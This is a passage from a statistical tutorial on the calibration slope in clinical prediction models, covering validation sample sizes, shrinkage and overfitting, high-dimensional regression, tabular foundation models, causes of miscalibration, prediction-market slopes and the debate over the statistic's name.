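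For the GUSTO-I example, with 2,188 patients, an event rate of 6.2% and an AUC of 0.81, the short formula gives a standard error of 0.078, and so an interval 0.30 wide. Takano and colleagues' interval has the same width. Their theory explains that, in large samples, a bootstrap-corrected slope differs from the model's true slope by about as much as a slope from a new sample of the same size would.

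### Five simulated validations

The 2016 simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, in which four predictors have known weights, illustrates these standard errors. They fitted a model of the correct form to 100, 10,000 or 10 million patients and tested it on new patients from the same population. Each row is one random draw, with standard errors in brackets.

| Example | Development cases | Validation cases | Calibration slope | Calibration-in-the-large |
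|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 (0.29) | −0.18 (0.21) |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.80 (0.03) | −0.28 (0.02) |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.75 (0.27) | 0.03 (0.21) |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 (0.03) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| 5 | 10 million | 10 million | 1.00 (0.0009) | 0.00 (0.0007) |

Examples 1 and 2 test the same model, and so do Examples 3 and 4. On 100 validation patients, the two models look similarly overfitted, with slopes of 0.71 and 0.75. On 10,000, their slopes are 0.80 and 1.00. The low slope of 0.75 in Example 3 was due to chance. Its 95% interval, about 0.22 to 1.28, includes 1, but a reader who saw only the point estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model was overfitted.

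Example 2 also shows an error that bootstrapping would have missed. The 100 development patients happened to include 56 events, although the true rate was 50%, and the model's predictions for new patients were too high on average. Resampling those 100 patients would reproduce the 56% event rate, so calibration-in-the-large would have looked fine.

### How many validation cases are enough

Van Calster and colleagues set minimums of 100 events and 100 non-events for the slope, and 200 of each for a smoothed curve. They based these partly on tests of an exactly correct model on data sets of 100 to 1,000 patients, where the curve varied more than the slope did. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) had already advised at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, after testing six published models on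 samples of different sizes from a large real data set.

Newer guidance replaces these round numbers with a calculation for each study, because two sets of 1,000 patients can give standard errors that differ by a factor of almost two, as the table above shows. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, calculate the sample size needed to estimate each of four measures with a target precision: the ratio of observed to expected events, the slope, the AUC and the net benefit of decisions based on the model. The study needs the largest of the four sample sizes, which they expect to be the one for the slope in most studies. In their example, a model of mechanical heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%, the slope requires 9,835 patients, of whom about 177 would have the event.

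The 2024 paper calculates sample sizes for the covid-19 model, assuming an event rate of 43% and an AUC of 0.77. A slope interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, while the other three measures require at most 423. To show what that precision looks like, the paper simulates 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model and plots all the calibration curves together. The table compares the result with those for other sample sizes. The slope intervals for the two smallest samples are scaled from the interval for 949 patients.

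| Patients | Events | Width of the slope's 95% interval | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 200 events, the old minimum for a curve, the 100 simulated curves still spanned 15 to 20 percentage points for most predicted probabilities, even though the model was perfect. Increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients reduces this spread only a little, so the researchers consider 949 a sensible target.

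The R and Stata package pmvalsampsize does these calculations. It needs the expected event rate, AUC and distribution of predictions, which a researcher can usually take from the paper that introduced the model. The 2024 paper advises assuming a true slope of 1, because assuming a lower one gives a smaller sample. The distribution of predictions is important and is the hardest input to guess. If the new clinic's patients resemble each other more than the original ones did, their logits will be closer together and the study will need more patients. A small pilot study can estimate this distribution, and its patients still count towards the final total.

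Many researchers use existing records, so they can't choose their sample size. Before paying for access to the data, they can use the number of patients to calculate the expected width of the slope's confidence interval. If the width is 0.6, a slope of 0.8 from those records would be compatible with anything from serious overfitting to none.

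## Relate the slope to overfitting and underfitting

Overfitting lowers the slope by an average amount that depends mainly on the number of estimated weights, the number of cases and how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome. A one-line calculation on the development data therefore gives a rough estimate of this reduction without bootstrapping. Underfitting is harder to detect because only some underfitted models have a slope above 1.

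### Why overfitting lowers the slope

Each weight a regression estimates is the true weight plus an error that depends on which patients happened to be in the development data. In new patients, these errors raise some logits and lower others for reasons unrelated to risk, so the predictions vary more between patients than the true risks do.

Suppose a model has ten uncorrelated predictors, each with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 0.2. Across patients, the true logits have a variance of 10 × 0.2² = 0.40. The developers have 500 patients, about 20% of whom had the event, and p(1 − p) averages about 0.15, so the error in each estimated weight has a variance of about 1/(500 × 0.15) = 0.0133. Together the ten errors raise the variance of the linear predictor by 0.133, to 0.533.

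The calibration slope is approximately the slope of a regression of the true logits on the estimated ones, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the estimated logits. On average the errors are unrelated to the true logits, so they leave the covariance at 0.40, but they increase the variance. This gives

expected slope ≈ signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) = 0.40 / 0.533 = 0.75.

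### The shrinkage formula

In real data nobody knows the signal variance, but the model's chi-square statistic provides an estimate. This statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the model and that of a model with only a constant. If none of the m predictors had any relation to the outcome, the statistic would still average about m, because the regression would fit chance patterns. Real relations add about n × (average p(1 − p)) × signal variance, which is 500 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 30 in the example. The expected chi-square is therefore 40, of which 30 is signal and 10 is noise, and the slope estimate is

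(χ² − m) / χ² = (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75.

Statisticians call this the heuristic shrinkage factor, because multiplying the weights by it would remove the expected overfitting. According to the 2025 paper by Pavlou and colleagues, the formula comes from van Houwelingen and le Cessie's work in 1990 and is closely related to results Copas published in 1983 and 1997. Van Houwelingen and le Cessie also proposed estimating the factor by cross-validation, as the slope for the out-of-sample predictions. Vach (2001), in *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage*, examined why factors obtained this way tend to be smaller than 1. Van Houwelingen (2001), in *Shrinkage and Penalized Likelihood as Methods to Improve Predictive Accuracy*, reviewed both approaches alongside ridge regression and the lasso, a penalty that can set some weights to exactly zero.

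As with the bootstrap, the calculation has to allow for predictor selection, so m includes the parameters that the developers tried and dropped. Suppose the model with all 25 candidate parameters had a chi-square of 50, and the model with the six they kept had a chi-square of 40. Counting only those six gives a factor of (40 − 6)/40 = 0.85. Counting all 25 gives (50 − 25)/50 = 0.50, which is closer to the truth.

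The factor is negative when the chi-square is smaller than m. For example, ten predictors with a chi-square of 8 give −0.25, which would reverse every prediction. An R help page hosted by Quantargo recommends building the model differently in such cases.

### How many development cases a model needs

The formula can also be used to estimate the sample size needed for a target factor. A factor of 0.9 requires a chi-square ten times the number of parameters, and the chi-square grows with the number of cases. The ten-predictor model above would need a chi-square of 100, and therefore about 1,500 patients instead of 500.

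Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, turned this into a rule. They measure the strength of the predictors with the Cox–Snell R², which equals 1 − exp(−χ²/n). Overfitting inflates R² on the development data, so they assume that the value to expect on new cases, R², is S times the development value, where S is the target factor. The chi-square is then −n·ln(1 − R²/S). Substituting this into S = 1 − m/χ² and solving for n gives

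n = m / [(S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S)].

*Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary artery disease, applies the rule with 32 parameters and an assumed R² of 0.15. With S = 0.9, the logarithm is −0.1823 and the formula gives 32/0.01823, or 1,756 participants after rounding up.

Riley and colleagues set two further criteria, and the study needs the largest of the three sample sizes. The sample must be large enough that the development data don't exaggerate Nagelkerke's R² (the Cox–Snell R² rescaled to have a maximum of 1) by more than 0.05, and large enough to estimate the overall event rate precisely. Their method replaces an older rule of ten events per parameter. In their examples, a model to diagnose Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, needs at least 4.8 events per parameter, while a model to predict recurrent blood clots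 in the veins needs at least 23. A fixed ratio can't suit both, because it takes far more cases to distinguish the effects of weak predictors from chance variation.

The formula gives too small a sample size when a model discriminates well. It assumes that p(1 − p) is similar for all patients, but a model with a high AUC gives some patients probabilities near 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is small. To reach an average slope of 0.9, the sample has to be about 20% larger than the formula gives at an AUC of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and twice as large at 0.90. Pavlou and colleagues correct most of this shortfall by entering a lower AUC into the formula. For ten predictors and a 10% event rate, they replace 0.85 with 0.804, which increases the sample size by 42%.

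### An average slope of 0.9 is not a guarantee

Any one model can miss the target slope, so Pavlou and colleagues calculate the probability that a model's true slope will fall between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated logistic regressions with an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.70, each fitted to a sample just large enough for a median slope of 0.9. The probability was 54% with four predictors, 73% with twelve, and about 80% with twenty.

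The expected slope is 0.9 however many predictors a model has, but the slope varies more around that value in models with few predictors because the formula gives them smaller samples. For five predictors, an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.80, the required sample is only 300 patients. Pavlou and colleagues' approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 for the slope here, so roughly a third of such models would have a slope below 0.77 or above 1.03.

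They recommend a sample size that gives an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, though they acknowledge that these figures are a matter of judgement. With four predictors, this requires 2.7 times as many patients as the older calculation, but with 18 or more the two calculations give similar sample sizes. Their free R package, samplesizedev, does the calculation by simulation and accepts other limits.

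### When there are hundreds of predictors

The signal-and-noise argument assumes that the errors in the weights average zero and have the size that textbook formulas give. Both assumptions fail when the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. Sur and Candès (2018) showed this in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* by simulating 4,000 cases with 800 predictors, each scaled to a variance of 1/4,000. The true logits had a variance of 5, so about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The estimated weights clustered around 1.499 times their true values, and the standard deviation of the errors was 4.74 instead of the textbook 2.66.

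These figures imply a calibration slope of about 0.48. On new cases, the linear predictor has a variance of 1.499² × 5 + 0.2 × 4.744² = 15.7, where 0.2 is the ratio of predictors to cases. Its covariance with the true logit is 1.499 × 5 = 7.5, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 7.5/15.7.

The slope is lower still, because patients with the same prediction have different true logits. Their event rate is the average of their probabilities, and this average is closer to 0.5 than the probability at their average logit. For example, logits of 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, while the middle logit of 2 corresponds to 0.88. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, derived a formula for the recalibration slope that includes both effects. In the terms used here, it is approximately

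slope ≈ (covariance / variance of the predicted logits) / √(1 + 0.39v),

where v is the variance of the true logits among patients with the same prediction. They proved the result for the probit curve, which is very close to the logistic curve after rescaling. Here v is 1.43, and the slope is about 0.38.

| | 10 cases per predictor | 5 cases per predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights relative to true weights | 1.17 | 1.50 |
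| Slope expected from textbook errors | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Slope implied by Sur and Candès' theory | 0.65 | 0.38 |

With a slope of 0.38, events predicted with 90% probability happen about 70% of the time. The model has exactly the right form, and Sur and Candès describe ten cases per predictor as commonly considered safe. But a variance of 5 means the predictors are unusually strong, and they found less inflation with weaker predictors. Their theory assumes normally distributed predictors, although it also held in a simulation where predictors took the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic variants do.

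With too many predictors, a weighted sum of them can perfectly separate the cases with the event from those without it. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. If the predictors are pure noise, this happens once there are fewer than about two cases per predictor.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved a related result for large samples with many cases per predictor. If the predictors are normally distributed and the numbers of cases and predictors grow together, the event happens less often than predicted at every predicted probability above 0.5 and, by symmetry, more often at every probability below 0.5. The error is roughly proportional to the number of predictors divided by the number of cases. Textbook theory instead keeps the number of predictors fixed, and predictions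 from a large sample are then about equally likely to be too extreme or too moderate. Both results are compatible with the shrinkage formula, because the slope's average shortfall below 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n and its random variation only in proportion to 1/√n. With few predictors, chance can therefore easily push the slope above 1, but with hundreds it almost never will.

### Slopes above 1

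Multiplying every logit by a constant divides the slope by that constant. For example, a model whose logits are 0.8 times the correct ones has a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25. It predicts 85% for a patient whose true risk is 90%, and 15% for one whose true risk is 10%.

A slope above 1 usually comes from too strong a correction for overfitting. If a regression has a slope of 0.75 on new cases, multiplying its weights by 0.75 would bring the slope to 1, but multiplying them by 0.6 would bring it to 1.25. Developers don't know the right factor and have to estimate it from the same limited data that caused the overfitting. They face the same difficulty when they choose the strength of a penalty, such as the one in ridge regression. Shrinking the weights is essential when a model has very many predictors, but *Think before you shrink* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2023) notes that statisticians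 have debated its use in models with few, and proposes alternatives to the default methods.

Pavlou and colleagues tested shrinkage on the records of 16,679 people who had heart valve surgery in Great Britain and Ireland, 7% of whom died in hospital. They repeatedly drew development samples of 2,250 or 2,740 patients, fitted models with 11 predictors, and validated each model on the remaining patients. With ordinary logistic regression, the median calibration slope at the smaller sample size was close to the intended 0.9. Shrinkage moved the slope closer to 1 on average but made it vary more between samples. The researchers had previously found that standard ridge regression tends to underfit. Here, a modified way of choosing the penalty gave slopes that were closer to 1 and less variable.

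In small samples this extra variation can cancel much of the benefit. In Pavlou and colleagues' simulations with six predictors, shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) reached similarly cautious conclusions in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*. So did Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, where they found the problem was worst in small samples. Pavlou and colleagues advise calculating the sample size as if shrinkage won't be used, then using it anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

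### Leaving out a useful predictor

A model can also underfit because it lacks information, and then the slope usually stays at 1. Suppose a disease depends on age and smoking, and the four groups in the table are equally large.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 60 and over | 30% | 60% | 45% |

A model that uses only age, fitted to plenty of data, predicts a risk of 20% for everyone under 60 and 45% for everyone else. The event happens at exactly those rates in the two age groups, so the slope is 1 and calibration-in-the-large is 0. But the model predicts 45% for older smokers, whose risk is 60%, and its AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.71 for a model that uses both age and smoking.

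The predictions are closer to the average than the patients' true risks are. The slope doesn't detect this because it compares each prediction with the event rate among all patients who get that prediction, and older smokers get the same predictions as older non-smokers. The slope of any logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood approaches 1 as its development data grow, even if the model has the wrong form, because the score equations that hold in the sample then hold in the population too.

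In De Cock Campo's simulation of counts, the model with only one of the five predictors had a slope above 1. This was probably due to chance rather than a real exception, because the same algebra applies to his models. He ran a single simulation with 1,000 validation cases, and predictions from one predictor vary little, which makes the slope imprecise.

A calibration slope of 1 doesn't show that a simple model is complex enough. In their 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues suggest simpler models for small data sets, with fewer predictors or a less flexible algorithm, but warn that models that are too simple can predict poorly. Comparing a simple model's AUC or Brier score with that of a richer model can show how much performance the simple model loses.

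### A simulation with known risks

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* measures calibration slopes both below and above 1 in the same simulated patients. Its author, Ebrahim, registered the protocol on 8 October 2026, before the main run, including the rules for calling one model better than another. The study tests three tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on simulated data tables. They read the development data as a prompt and output probabilities for new patients without fitting any weights to those data. The study mainly compares them with FLIC, a logistic regression with a mild penalty that keeps the weights finite when events are few. FLIC also adjusts the intercept so that the average prediction matches the event rate.

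The 48 core scenarios combine event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, and four ways for eight predictors to determine the risk. In the simplest, the logit is a weighted sum of the predictors, as logistic regression assumes. The others add curved effects, add interactions between predictors, or replace the logistic curve with an asymmetric one. Ebrahim ran the foundation models on 150 to 200 simulated data sets per scenario and FLIC on 500. Chance in the validation samples hardly affects the slopes because they use the patients' true risks.

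For the question about the slope, the protocol singled out eight scenarios, which have a 10% event rate and 200 or 500 development patients.

| Model | Median slope | Verdict in the eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| FLIC | 0.72 to 0.75 (200 patients) | too extreme in 7 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.83 to 0.85 (200 patients) | too extreme in 4, unclear in 4 |
| Mitra-v2 | not too far from 1 | close to 1 in 4, unclear in 4 |
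| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.02 to 1.19 (all eight) | close to 1 in 2, too moderate in 1, unclear in 5 |

FLIC's result is close to the shrinkage formula's prediction. With eight predictors, 200 patients, a 10% event rate and an AUC of 0.80, the expected chi-square is about 32, and (32 − 8)/32 is 0.75. FLIC's median slope was also nearly the same for all four kinds of risk, although the regression has the right form for only one of them. At this sample size, the slope mostly reflected the number of patients and was of almost no use for detecting curves and interactions missing from the model.

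TabPFN-3.5 erred slightly in the other direction. Its pretraining may act like strong shrinkage, which would explain why its predictions were more moderate than FLIC's, but the study did not test this. By the registered rules, none of the foundation models was better than FLIC in these eight scenarios. With 200 patients, their slopes tended to be closer to 1 than FLIC's, but the confidence intervals were often too wide to draw a conclusion. The foundation models were clearly better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate (about six events), where FLIC's median slope was as low as 0.53.

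The advantage disappears as the data grow, because FLIC's median slope is 0.98 to 0.99 with 3,000 patients. Many individual models still didn't meet the study's definition of weak calibration, which requires a slope within 0.1 of 1, an intercept within 0.1 of 0 and an average prediction within one percentage point of the average risk (0.3 points at the 3% event rate). FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met it in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, and in 35% to 50% at 3%. Riley and colleagues' formula gave minimum sample sizes of 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. Those sizes are meant to produce an average slope of 0.9, the lowest slope that meets the study's definition.

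TabICLv2 did worse with large samples because of its default temperature of 0.9. The model divides every logit by the temperature, so the default makes the logits 11% larger. As a result, the median slope settled near 0.9 instead of 1. When Ebrahim set the temperature to 1.0 at a 10% event rate and 3,000 patients, the slope was close to 1, and the share of weakly calibrated samples rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

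## Rule out other causes of a slope away from one

Researchers often blame overfitting for a low slope without checking the alternatives. Allotey, Snell and colleagues tested 24 published models of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, on the records of 217,415 women in Britain (MEMTAB symposium abstract, 2020). The slopes were generally below 1, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They may well be right, because many such models come from small data sets. But a slope can also move away from 1 because the new patients differ from those used to develop the model, because the predictors were measured differently, or by chance.

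### Few events and near-perfect separation

Chance is the easiest cause to check because it needs only the confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, the deviation may be due to chance. Having few events mostly makes the estimated slope vary more in both directions, but it also biases the slope slightly upward because maximum likelihood exaggerates coefficients in small samples.

The upward tendency becomes extreme when a model separates the two outcomes almost perfectly. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a risk of 2% and another 50 a risk of 98%, and both figures are exactly right. If nobody in the low-risk group has the event, that group's fitted event rate is 0, which has an infinite logit, so the estimated slope is infinite. The same happens if everyone in the high-risk group has the event. At least one of these happens in about 60% of such samples, and most software then stops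 at some large number and prints a warning. The slope is 1 if one patient in each group has the unexpected outcome, and 0.82 if two patients in each group do.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, randomly split a data set of 569 breast tumours into development and validation cases 1,000 times. A model using ten measurements of each tumour had an AUC of 0.985 and an average slope of 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.23. With all thirty measurements, the AUC rose to 0.995, and the average slope and the standard deviation of the slopes both rose to 1.93, even after the authors capped the most extreme 2.5% of slopes at each end. Their regressions used a ridge penalty, so some of the excess over 1 may be real underfitting, but the slopes vary too much to tell how much.

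They also report an average slope of 9.55, with a standard deviation of 26.52, for a model of death in intensive care, and again suggest near-separation as the cause. That explanation is doubtful, because the model used only vital signs and its AUC was below 0.75. Its average predicted risk also seems to have been around 44%, although only 8.6% of patients died. A slope like this is a reason to inspect the predictions, and it shouldn't be reported as a finding about the model.

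When the AUC is close to 1, a likelihood-ratio interval for the slope is more informative than the estimate. Under complete separation, the interval has a finite lower limit and no upper limit, so the data may rule out a very low slope but never a very high one.

### Different patients or a different outcome

If a model's predicted risks are correct for every combination of its inputs, the expected calibration slope stays at 1 when the mix of patients changes. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor also leaves the slope at 1 and changes only calibration-in-the-large. This is roughly what happens when a model built in a university hospital, where the disease is common, overestimates risk in a regional hospital.

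The slope does change when the model lacks a predictor whose distribution changes. In the earlier example of a disease that depends on age and smoking, the model that used only age had a slope of 1, and half of each age group smoked. If the same model is used in a town where half of the younger people but only 10% of the older people smoke, and the risk for each combination of age and smoking is unchanged, the older group's event rate is 33% instead of the predicted 45%, and the slope falls to 0.57.

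Slow changes in a whole population can have a similar effect. *Against reflexive recalibration*, an article in a journal on diagnostic and prognostic research, suggests this as a reason why an American model overestimated cardiovascular risk in a newer cohort. The model's development data were decades old, and people's intake of salt and trans fat had since changed.

The outcome may also be defined or recorded differently in the new data. Suppose a hospital's records wrongly list the disease for 3% of the patients who don't have it. Patients with a true risk of 2% then appear to have a rate of 4.9%, while those with a true risk of 30% appear to have a rate of 32.1%. The errors more than double the rate in the low-risk group but barely change it in the high-risk group, so a perfect model would have a slope of 0.73 across these two groups. Missed diagnoses also lower the slope, but mainly when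 many patients have high predicted risks. If the event is defined by a threshold on an ordered outcome, a stricter or looser threshold can change the slope when the predictors' effects differ between thresholds. Before comparing slopes, an analyst should check how each study defined the event, who recorded it and how long follow-up lasted.

### Predictors measured differently

Random error in a predictor matters mainly when one setting has more of it than the other. Suppose a model has one predictor with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and a cheaper test adds random error with a variance of 0.25.

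| Test used in development | Test used in validation | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 1.00 |
| Accurate | Cheaper | 0.77 |
| Cheaper | Accurate | 1.30 |
| Cheaper | Cheaper | 1.00 |

In the second row, the error spreads out the predictions but not the risks, just as errors in the weights do in an overfitted model. In the third row, the developers' regression estimated a smaller weight because the test was noisy, and that weight is too small for the accurate test, so the model looks underfitted. In a model with many predictors, one poorly measured predictor moves the slope much less.

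Systematic errors have simpler effects. If every reading is 10 units too high, only calibration-in-the-large changes. If an assay reads 20% too high at every level, it stretches the logits by 20% and the calibration slope becomes 1/1.2, or 0.83.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, used algebra and simulations to study differences in how predictors are measured. They note that these differences are common and can come from a different measurement protocol or test manufacturer. A model can validate well and still be miscalibrated in ordinary clinics if the validation researchers measured predictors as carefully as the developers did and the clinics don't. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose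 estimating the likely effect in advance, and illustrate this with body mass index in a model of diabetes risk.

Differences in record-keeping can also cause miscalibration. A prostate cancer risk calculator, developed in a screening trial that required every man's family history, underestimated risk in North American and European clinics. *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests this may be because clinical records mention a relative's cancer only when it was aggressive. If so, some men with a blank entry would have reported a family history in the trial.

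### Predictor effects that differ

Sometimes a predictor is measured the same way in both settings but its relation to the outcome differs. If a model's only predictor has a weight of 0.8 and the right weight in the new setting is 0.4, the calibration slope is 0.5.

Treatment is a common reason for such differences, and the model's own predictions may prompt it. Suppose patients have predicted risks of 10% and 40%, both correct without treatment, and doctors respond by giving the second group a drug that halves their risk. The observed rates are now 10% and 20%, and the slope is 0.45, although the predictions were accurate and useful. Van Calster and colleagues give an example in which the model doesn't prompt the change in treatment. European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which may make older models of IVF success less well calibrated.

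To look for a predictor whose effect differs, an analyst can add it to the recalibration model:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b·logit(p) + c·x.

If c is clearly different from 0, the weight of x is still wrong after b rescales all the weights. With many predictors, some values of c will look large by chance. Even a clear result could reflect either a real difference in the effect of x or a difference in how x was measured, because random error in x also weakens its relation to the outcome. Separating the two requires information from outside the validation data, such as the measurement protocols or a group of patients measured both ways.

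### The Innsbruck validation

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model whose slope could have several of these causes. The model, a logistic regression, predicted obstructive coronary artery disease in patients with stable chest pain. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had the disease, the AUC was 0.69, the intercept −1.04 and the slope 0.63.

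Chance doesn't explain the slope of 0.63, because with about 2,150 patients who had the disease, its standard error is only about 0.03. Separation doesn't explain it either, because an AUC of 0.69 is far too low. Overfitting is also unlikely to be the main cause. If the predictors were about as informative at the original centres, the true logits had a variance of about 0.5, and the signal part of the model's chi-square was about 570. By the shrinkage formula, a slope of 0.63 would then require more than 300 estimated weights, far more than a model of this kind would normally have.

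The predictions were also much too high in Innsbruck, even though disease was more common there than at the original centres, and a higher prevalence might be expected to make predictions too low. The intercept of −1.04 means that the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. Since 44% of patients had the disease, the average prediction must have been around 65%.

That could happen if doctors in Innsbruck recorded symptoms or risk factors more liberally, if they counted fewer narrowings as obstructive, or if the usual risk factors were less informative among the patients referred there. Estimating new weights from the Innsbruck data improved the calibration, but it would have done so in any of these cases. A researcher who saw only the slope of 0.63 might have recommended a larger development sample, which would probably have made little difference.

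### Slopes in prediction markets

A slope can be far from 1 even when nobody fitted a model. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract there pays one dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. Le fitted the logistic recalibration model with prices in place of a model's predictions. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi, by subject and time left until the contract closed.

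| Subject | Under 1 hour | 1 to 2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents. With a slope of 1.83 and no other error, contracts priced at 70 cents pay out about 83% of the time. Weather prices in the last hour were too extreme. Le checked these results with curves that don't assume a straight line on the logit scale. At a price of 75 cents, the curves gave payout rates of 89% for politics and 69% for weather.

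No one estimated any weights here, so the slope must come from how people trade. Economists have long known that bettors tend to overprice outsiders and underprice favourites, which produces a slope above 1. Le notes that economists have offered several reasons for this, including attitudes to risk and misjudged probabilities, and describes the slopes without claiming to know their cause.

The study also shows how a pooled slope can mislead. Political contracts had a slope of 0.93 between one and three hours before closing, the only period in which it was below 1. Contracts about the Trump administration made up 63% of the political trades in that period and had a slope of 1.08. The slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for a small group about the Biden administration. The pooled slope describes none of these groups, which is a reason to compute the slope separately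 for large subgroups in medical data too.

Millions of trades also contain less information than the same number of independent trades would, because one election can settle many contracts and thousands of trades in the same contract share one outcome. When Le treated each event as a single cluster, the standard errors were around 50 times larger than if every trade were independent, and about half of the variation between slopes was estimation noise. Patients from the same hospital or repeated visits by the same patient cause a milder version of this problem.

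### The dispute over the name

Many things can move the slope, which is partly why people ask what it measures. Stevens and Poppe argue that it measures spread, as Cox wrote in 1958. They also argue for dropping the name "calibration slope" because it leads people to treat a slope of 1 as proof of good calibration.

One of their two kinds of evidence is how researchers use the statistic. Of the 33 validation papers they reviewed, 25 explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration, one interpreted it as a measure of discrimination, and seven gave no interpretation. Seventeen reported no other measure of calibration, nine also reported the intercept, six used some other measure of the average error, and one forced the intercept to be zero. One paper described a slope of 0.80 as "reasonable calibration" without further comment.

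The other is a set of 12 studies of deep vein thrombosis. Snell and colleagues had developed a model on 11 of them, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this until each study had been the test set. Stevens and Poppe found that the slope in the 12 tests had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic (another name for the AUC) and 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed events.

The slope's lack of correlation with the average error is convincing, and it agrees with the algebra, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the slope. The 0.95 correlation is weaker evidence that the slope measures discrimination. Any two of the 12 models shared most of their development data, so the models were nearly identical and their logits probably had a similar spread in each test. When the spread is fixed, the slope and the AUC both depend on how strongly the logits relate to the outcome,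 so they rise and fall together. But doubling every logit halves the slope and doesn't change the AUC, so the correlation would probably be much lower among models built in different ways.

Wang replied to the article in a letter titled "Calibration slope versus discrimination slope: shoes on the wrong feet". The discrimination slope is a separate statistic, the average prediction among cases with the event minus the average among cases without it. Stevens and Poppe answered in 2020 with a reply subtitled "validation stands on three feet, not two". The three feet are probably bias, spread and ordering, the parts into which they divided performance in their abstract for that year's MEMTAB symposium. These correspond to calibration-in-the-large, the calibration slope and discrimination. In this scheme, calibration as people often define it needs low bias and adequate spread, while good discrimination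 needs correct spread and correct ordering. But the AUC depends only on ordering, so a good AUC doesn't need correct spread.

Other statisticians largely agree on the substance but have kept the name "calibration slope". Van Calster and colleagues write that the slope "evaluates the spread of the estimated risks", and advise reporting it with the intercept and a calibration curve at external validation. Stevens and Poppe accept that the term is deeply embedded, and their most important recommendation is not to report the slope as the only measure of calibration.

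### Other statistics called "calibration slope"

Some papers use "calibration slope" for a different calculation. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, tested whether artificial patient records can replace real ones for building cardiovascular risk models. They sorted people into 20 groups by predicted risk and fitted a straight line through the origin to the groups' observed event rates and average predictions. They call this line's gradient the calibration slope and use its distance from 1 to summarize miscalibration.

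The gradient of the line through the origin can differ greatly from the logistic slope. For the earlier table of five predictions with a logistic slope of 0.6, the gradient is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect. If the predictions are 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% and the event rates are exactly half of those, the gradient is 0.5 but the logistic slope is about 0.96. At low risks, the gradient mostly measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average, so it is closer to a ratio of observed to expected events.

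The direction of the error is also easy to confuse. Kuo and colleagues label a gradient below 1 as underprediction, but it means that the predictions are too high, because the line gives the observed rate as a multiple of the predicted one. They then take the gradient's distance from 1, which discards the direction. For their best generator of artificial records, that distance was 0.048 in the whole population, smaller than the 0.065 for a model built on real data. But within five groups defined by social disadvantage, it was between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the real data. Errors in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the whole population.

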